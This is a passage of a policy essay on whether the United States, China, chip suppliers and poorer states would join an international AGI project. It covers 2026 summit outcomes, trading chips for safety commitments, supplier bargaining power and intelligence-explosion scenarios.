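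Cost-sharing would still help if the United States couldn't raise the money alone or wanted to limit its losses. But private investors are now paying for much of the work. In November, Business Standard described Anthropic's stock market listing as a record $81.3 billion.

The United States might also sign to attract and keep talent. Foreign researchers might become reluctant to build AGI for a country that could then dominate their own, and some Americans might prefer an international project to a national one. Foreign vetoes would also make it harder for one person to abuse the technology. Americans who fear a future president therefore have good reason to want such vetoes, though a president has much less reason to want them.

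A secure supply of chips would probably appeal to the current administration more than any other reason to sign. A treaty could bring priority access to TSMC's chips, as well as promises from governments to buy chips years ahead, which would give TSMC and ASML the confidence to expand.

But the United States would be sharing a lead it still hopes to extend. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, near the top of the three-to-eight-month range of other estimates from June. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips and calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the United States expects better chips to widen its lead, it has little reason to sign now.

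Secrecy is also a bigger concern than it was a year ago. An alleged case of espionage involving Nvidia has encouraged members of Congress who want stricter export controls. China's foreign ministry calls the accusations groundless. Even if they are, this is a bad time to ask senators to approve a treaty that would give foreign governments access to American model weights.

### What China says and what the talks produced

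China is publicly more open to cooperation but vague about sharing. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). He also promised $20 million for cooperation among Asian and Pacific economies on clean energy, small businesses and digital technology, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). If Intelsat for AGI made $1 trillion in a year, its reserve would pay Kenya alone more than 30 times the $20 million Xi promised.

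The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao goes further in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University. Sun proposes that the United States and China treat AI as a global public good and run joint projects through the UN in farming, disaster management and basic education. These projects would share useful products without giving anyone control over the leading models.

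The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a government dialogue | A schedule or signed text |
| Washington, September | A date for the next talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | New limits on AI, which Trump was reluctant to add |
| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions | A settlement on chips and export controls |

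The November result is uncertain. Bessent called the military agreement one of the trip's major achievements, but the Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting omits it and mentions only Xi's general call for human control. The two governments could therefore have different ideas of what they agreed to. Neither account mentions inspections.

The dialogue has modest aims. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help a later treaty, since inspectors from both countries would need tests they both trusted. But nothing the governments have announced would give either a share of the other's gains.

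### Should the United States trade chips for safety?

When the United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames this mismatch for the lack of progress. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, he opposes any deal that would ease chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable.

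Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also from Carnegie, that a government will do AI safety work badly if it does it only as a concession, because the work is difficult and the problems keep changing. In exchange for chips, for example, China might promise to test its models for help with biological weapons, then run a few easy tests and keep the chips.

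This is a good argument against trading chips for a vague promise of effort, but a weaker one against trading them for a commitment inspectors can measure. If China agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁷ FLOP, its motives would matter less than whether inspectors could count the chips and check how developers used them. The chips would still have to stay where the United States could switch them off, because otherwise China could break the promise and keep them.

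Sheehan doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible now. He suggests that each country improve safety for its own reasons and share methods that help much more with safety than with capability, such as a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He admits that this might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Others think a shared fear could support more. In the GCSP article, Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points out that rivals have cooperated on nuclear weapons, disease and the ozone layer, and that states recently agreed on treaties covering cybercrime and the oceans. He supports a light global compact with common definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua scholars, argues that Washington would first have to stop treating China only as a rival. The precedents Greminger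 cites make an agreement on common dangers more plausible, but they give much less support to sharing control of a technology that each side hopes will make it stronger.

The United States already allows AI chip sales to China, but in exchange for money. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy. The Next Web described the terms after the May summit: sales to China can't exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the chip, a laboratory must check each shipment, buyers must certify that they won't use the chips for military purposes, and 25% of the revenue goes through the United States. By November, Bessent saw few Chinese orders. If China would rather develop its own chips, offering more H200s won't persuade it to accept much restraint.

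China also has leverage, and it has already used it, whereas a Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines is still hypothetical. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

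Neither of the main treaty designs suits China well. Under Intelsat for AGI, China could buy at most 23% of the equity and would face an American majority on ordinary decisions, which hardly fits Xi's call for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". MIRI's halt would give China a veto equal to that of the United States. But Sun insists that cooperation must not create a "G2", a world run by two powers, and a halt run by two governments would look much like that. China would have to explain it to the dozens of countries it has invited into the World AI Cooperation Organization.

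### What the chip suppliers could withhold

American allies have more to bargain with than they have used so far. The Netherlands could hold back ASML's chipmaking machines, Japan the light-sensitive chemicals that factories use to print chips, and South Korea high-speed memory. A Korean refusal would hurt soonest, because every new AI chip needs this memory, while a chipmaking machine lasts for years. The American company Micron also makes the memory, but it would struggle to replace both of its Korean competitors.

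Forethought suggests several other threats. The suppliers could sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, or buy as many chips as possible and offer them only to an international project. Forethought concedes that many of these ideas are "far outside the current realm of likelihood".

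The suppliers' record supports that caution. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan used their position to help Washington, joining it in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A confrontation with the United States would also harm the suppliers badly, because ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California, and American troops help defend Japan and South Korea.

Whether the suppliers would earn more by bargaining as a bloc depends on what each sells. Suppose a deal is worth $90 billion, and everyone whose agreement is essential gets an equal share. If the United States could buy the same part from either Japan or South Korea, it could get them to underbid each other until the seller earned almost nothing. As a bloc, they would together get half, or $45 billion.

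But suppose the United States needed both Dutch machines and Korean memory. Either supplier could then block the deal alone, so a three-way split would give the two suppliers $30 billion each, or $60 billion together. If they merged into a bloc, they would be one of two parties and get only $45 billion. A bloc would still be harder to punish, and it would reduce the risk that one supplier demanded too much and wrecked the deal. It would help most with votes, because any four founders of Intelsat for AGI could block a major decision if the treaty included the founders' test.

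The United States is trying to secure the supplies it needs for AI without giving partners any votes. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that have promised to cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and the Netherlands took part in the opening talks. Members get closer coordination with Washington and the prospect of joint investment, but no say over what American companies build.

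Membership of Pax Silica doesn't guarantee them chips either. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to require licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. Singapore was included even though it had signed. If Pax Silica secures chips for American companies, Washington will have one less reason to offer its allies a treaty.

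### What poorer states ask for

At the UN, poorer states have mostly asked for skills, money and fair access. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly that called for help in building AI capacity and for business conditions that don't discriminate between countries. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help build that capacity. That is about $4 for each person living in extreme poverty, so the fund could train officials and engineers but couldn't replace lost wages.

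They have also supported UN bodies in which every country has a voice. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. In February 2026, it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body controls any AI, so the American vote suggests that Washington would strongly resist one that did.

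Poorer states' best leverage is that the United States and China both want them as customers. The American action plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the benefits. Di recommends in *China's AI Strategy* that China use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. A government that needs software for its hospitals can ask both countries for better terms. Indonesia and Brazil have large enough markets to do this alone, while smaller countries would do better to buy together.

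The leverage that poorer states have as customers could fade quickly. A country whose AI can do almost any job may care much less about selling them subscriptions. Poorer states therefore have a reason to ask for long-term commitments, such as guaranteed computing time, while the United States and China are still competing for their business.

### If AGI seemed close

Governments say little about what they would do if AGI were months away, so the predictions come from analysts. Forethought considers two possibilities. In one, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and ordinary considerations such as cost influence them more. In the other, they take seriously an intelligence explosion in which algorithms become 100,000 times as efficient in a year and the economy doubles every year.

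Other countries would then fear losing all their power, and threats that seem absurd today might become believable. South Korea might stop shipping memory chips, and a nuclear power might threaten to attack data centres. Forethought thinks the United States would then accept much larger sacrifices, so a joint project would be more likely. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as the next electricity.

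Belief in an intelligence explosion could also make the United States less willing to share. The same news that frightened South Korea might convince the US government that it was about to win and no longer needed a deal. Forethought replies that the United States would give up little under its terms and would still control most decisions, so the threats wouldn't have to be very credible. That argument is reasonable for Intelsat for AGI, but not for a deal that gave China half of the gains.

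### What might change governments' minds

Forethought hopes that some event will suddenly change political opinion, and wants good designs ready when it does. It also suggests telling leaders more about the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Events in 2026 suggest that alarming news can lead to talks. By May, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that AI could help criminals attack banks. Singer thought such risks made talks with China worth trying again, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold them that month. The September agreement on an incident channel came after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

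But fear of the same hacking abilities also contributed to the American restrictions in June, which cut allies off from Anthropic's newest models. A warning can lead a government to keep a technology to itself as easily as to share it. A disaster that clearly began by accident might do more for cooperation than one that looked like an attack, which would give each side a reason to arm itself.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a more hopeful precedent. President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of nuclear war had been at least one in three, and Finke argues that this sort of fear led states to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. Eight months after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, but they didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. An intelligence explosion might leave states far less time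 to reach an agreement.
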